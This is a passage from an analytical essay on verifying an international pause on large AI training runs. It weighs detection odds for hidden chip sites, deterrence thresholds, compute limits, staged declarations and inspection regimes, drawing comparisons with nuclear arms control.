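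The formula probably overstates how much time helps. A building that looks like a hospital in January still looks like one in December, so repeated satellite passes may add nothing. Staff are a better source of new chances for detection, because they leave, quarrel or change their minds. If each person has a 0.1% chance of talking in any month, the chance that at least one of them talks that month is about 2% with 20 people and 18% with 200.

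### How much detection deters a breach

Monitors don't have to catch most breaches to discourage them. A government that considers cheating has to weigh the value of complying, C, against a gamble. If nobody discovers the breach in time it gets T, and if somebody does, it ends up in an open race worth R. Cheating stops being attractive when

chance of discovery ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

In Gan's illustrative example, C is 2.5, T is 3.2 and R is 1.0, so a 32% chance of discovery is enough. At the start of the pause, that is about 3% a month. After two years of compute growth, monitors have less than half as long to discover a breach, so they need a chance of about 6.5% a month.

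At the minimum level of deterrence, however, 68% of breaches attempted anyway would succeed. A government might attempt one because it misjudged its chances, or because its leaders cared more about winning than they do in the model. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for in the example. Stopping only 32% of attempts might satisfy someone who expects small breaches to do limited harm, but not MIRI, which thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

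The chance of discovery needed to deter a breach also depends heavily on T, the value of a successful breach. If T were 10 instead of 3.2, the chance would have to reach 83%. If T were 2.6, only slightly more than the value of complying, 6% would be enough. A low threshold could therefore deter many small breaches despite poor monitoring, provided that a small run brings only a small advantage and that discovery has serious consequences.

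*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that an agreement is most stable when the first country to defect gains little. If monitoring worked almost in real time, a violator might have only hours to gain a decisive advantage. Monitoring that fast seems achievable only for chips that inspectors are already watching.

Deterrence also requires the violator to believe that the other country will respond. In Gan's model, the response is to restart its own AI development. But in his scenario, a race that began at the start of the pause would carry an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a government that accepted this figure would rather keep waiting than join the race. No amount of monitoring could deter a breach at that point. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

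MIRI proposes other responses, starting with sanctions and escalating to cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of hardware. Sanctions are a believable threat, but they work slowly. Seizing hardware might stop a small country's project, but it is hard to imagine one nuclear power doing this to another. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what response would deter a violator, so we can't tell from their analysis of detection alone how much a given threshold would achieve.

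The nuclear record is moderately encouraging. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, the strongest monitoring systems have had no known major failures and detected the known attempts at serious violations. An earlier IAEA system that concentrated on declared sites missed major violations. Only a few attempts are known, though, and nobody can count the ones that remain secret.

### Finding a breach in time

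Nitze's standard of effective verification requires monitors to find a breach while governments can still respond, so the longer a response takes, the less time monitors have to find the breach. In the earlier example, monitors had a 74% chance of finding 10,000 chips before they reached 10^26 FLOP. If governments need a month to stop the run, the chance of finding the chips in time falls to 63%. In Gan's example, a one-month delay shortens the period for which both countries would support the pause from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay shortens it to 10.9.

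MIRI would allow inspections at 24 hours' notice when there are credible suspicions. A fixed yearly quota of visits, like the one negotiators discussed for the nuclear test ban, would work less well. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies a violator who can count the inspector's visits and choose when to cheat. Once inspectors had used up their quota, such a violator could cheat freely until the next year, so the inspectors would have to keep some visits in reserve.

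Governments could gain far more time by destroying chips and closing the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a dangerous project. They decided against this approach because it would also end most safe uses of AI.

### A high ban with a lower duty to declare

States could forbid only very large runs and require developers to declare smaller ones, as *A Narrow Path* proposes. Suppose inspecting declared runs halves the danger from permitted runs under the high threshold, from 10% to 5%. The total risk in the model then falls from 11% to 6%, slightly below the 6.5% for a ban with a low threshold, and developers can still train useful models. This estimate leaves out runs that developers fail to declare, and it assumes that inspectors can recognise a dangerous model in time to stop its training.

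The gap between the two thresholds also gives inspectors more time. If owners have to declare clusters above 100 chips, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s breaks the rule on its first day but needs more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. If monitors have a 5% chance of finding the site each month, they have an 86% chance of finding it before then. Governments could also fine the owners of small undeclared clusters and save the strongest responses for sites that could soon break the ban. Small breaches would then be less likely to cause a crisis.

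Even a duty to declare would be hard to verify between rivals. The War on the Rocks article's test case is an agreement that only requires the United States and China to declare runs above a certain size in advance. The article calls this case deliberately demanding.

### Starting with the largest sites

Another compromise is to lower the threshold in stages. Under one possible schedule, owners would have ten days to declare sites with more than 100,000 chips and another 30 days to declare those with more than 10,000, with smaller sites to follow. Inspectors could start with the sites that are easiest for them to check and gain experience before moving on to harder ones.

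The objection to staging is that it gives owners time to hide chips, and gives the most time to those who can hide them most easily. A few lorries could move a thousand H100s well within 40 days. Before a large site's deadline, its owner could spread the chips over buildings that inspectors wouldn't reach for months.

States could reduce this risk by phasing in inspections but requiring every owner above the final threshold to list its chips on the first day and get permission before moving them. Inspectors who later found an empty room would at least know how many chips were missing. This would work fairly well for companies with sales records, but it would do little about a government that had hidden its chips during the negotiations.

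Scher and colleagues describe a slower kind of staging, which begins with transparency measures and adds restrictions as political support grows. Gan examines Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence but pause development only in 2035. Six years might be enough to develop much better monitoring, but it would also be enough to build secret sites, so the plan depends on tracking chips well before the pause begins.

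### Lowering the threshold as detection improves

States could also begin with a threshold that they can enforce and lower it when monitors learn to find smaller sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, offers some grounds for expecting progress. They think states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort, even if developers can train large models across many small sites. Their proposals depend on installing special hardware in data centres, so the proposals would help more with monitoring declared sites than with finding hidden ones.

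Governments would need to agree on when detection had improved enough. They could run trials in which one side sets up a few test sites and the other tries to find them. But a successful trial would show a potential violator what the other side can see, and a failed one would show how large a site it could safely hide.

Tying the threshold to detection would also give a government that wanted a high threshold a reason to obstruct better monitoring, for example by refusing access to its airspace. To avoid this, states could fix the dates of the reductions in advance and allow a postponement only if both sides agreed. The threshold might then fall before monitors were ready, which would matter more if a single missed breach could be decisive than if missed breaches were mostly small.
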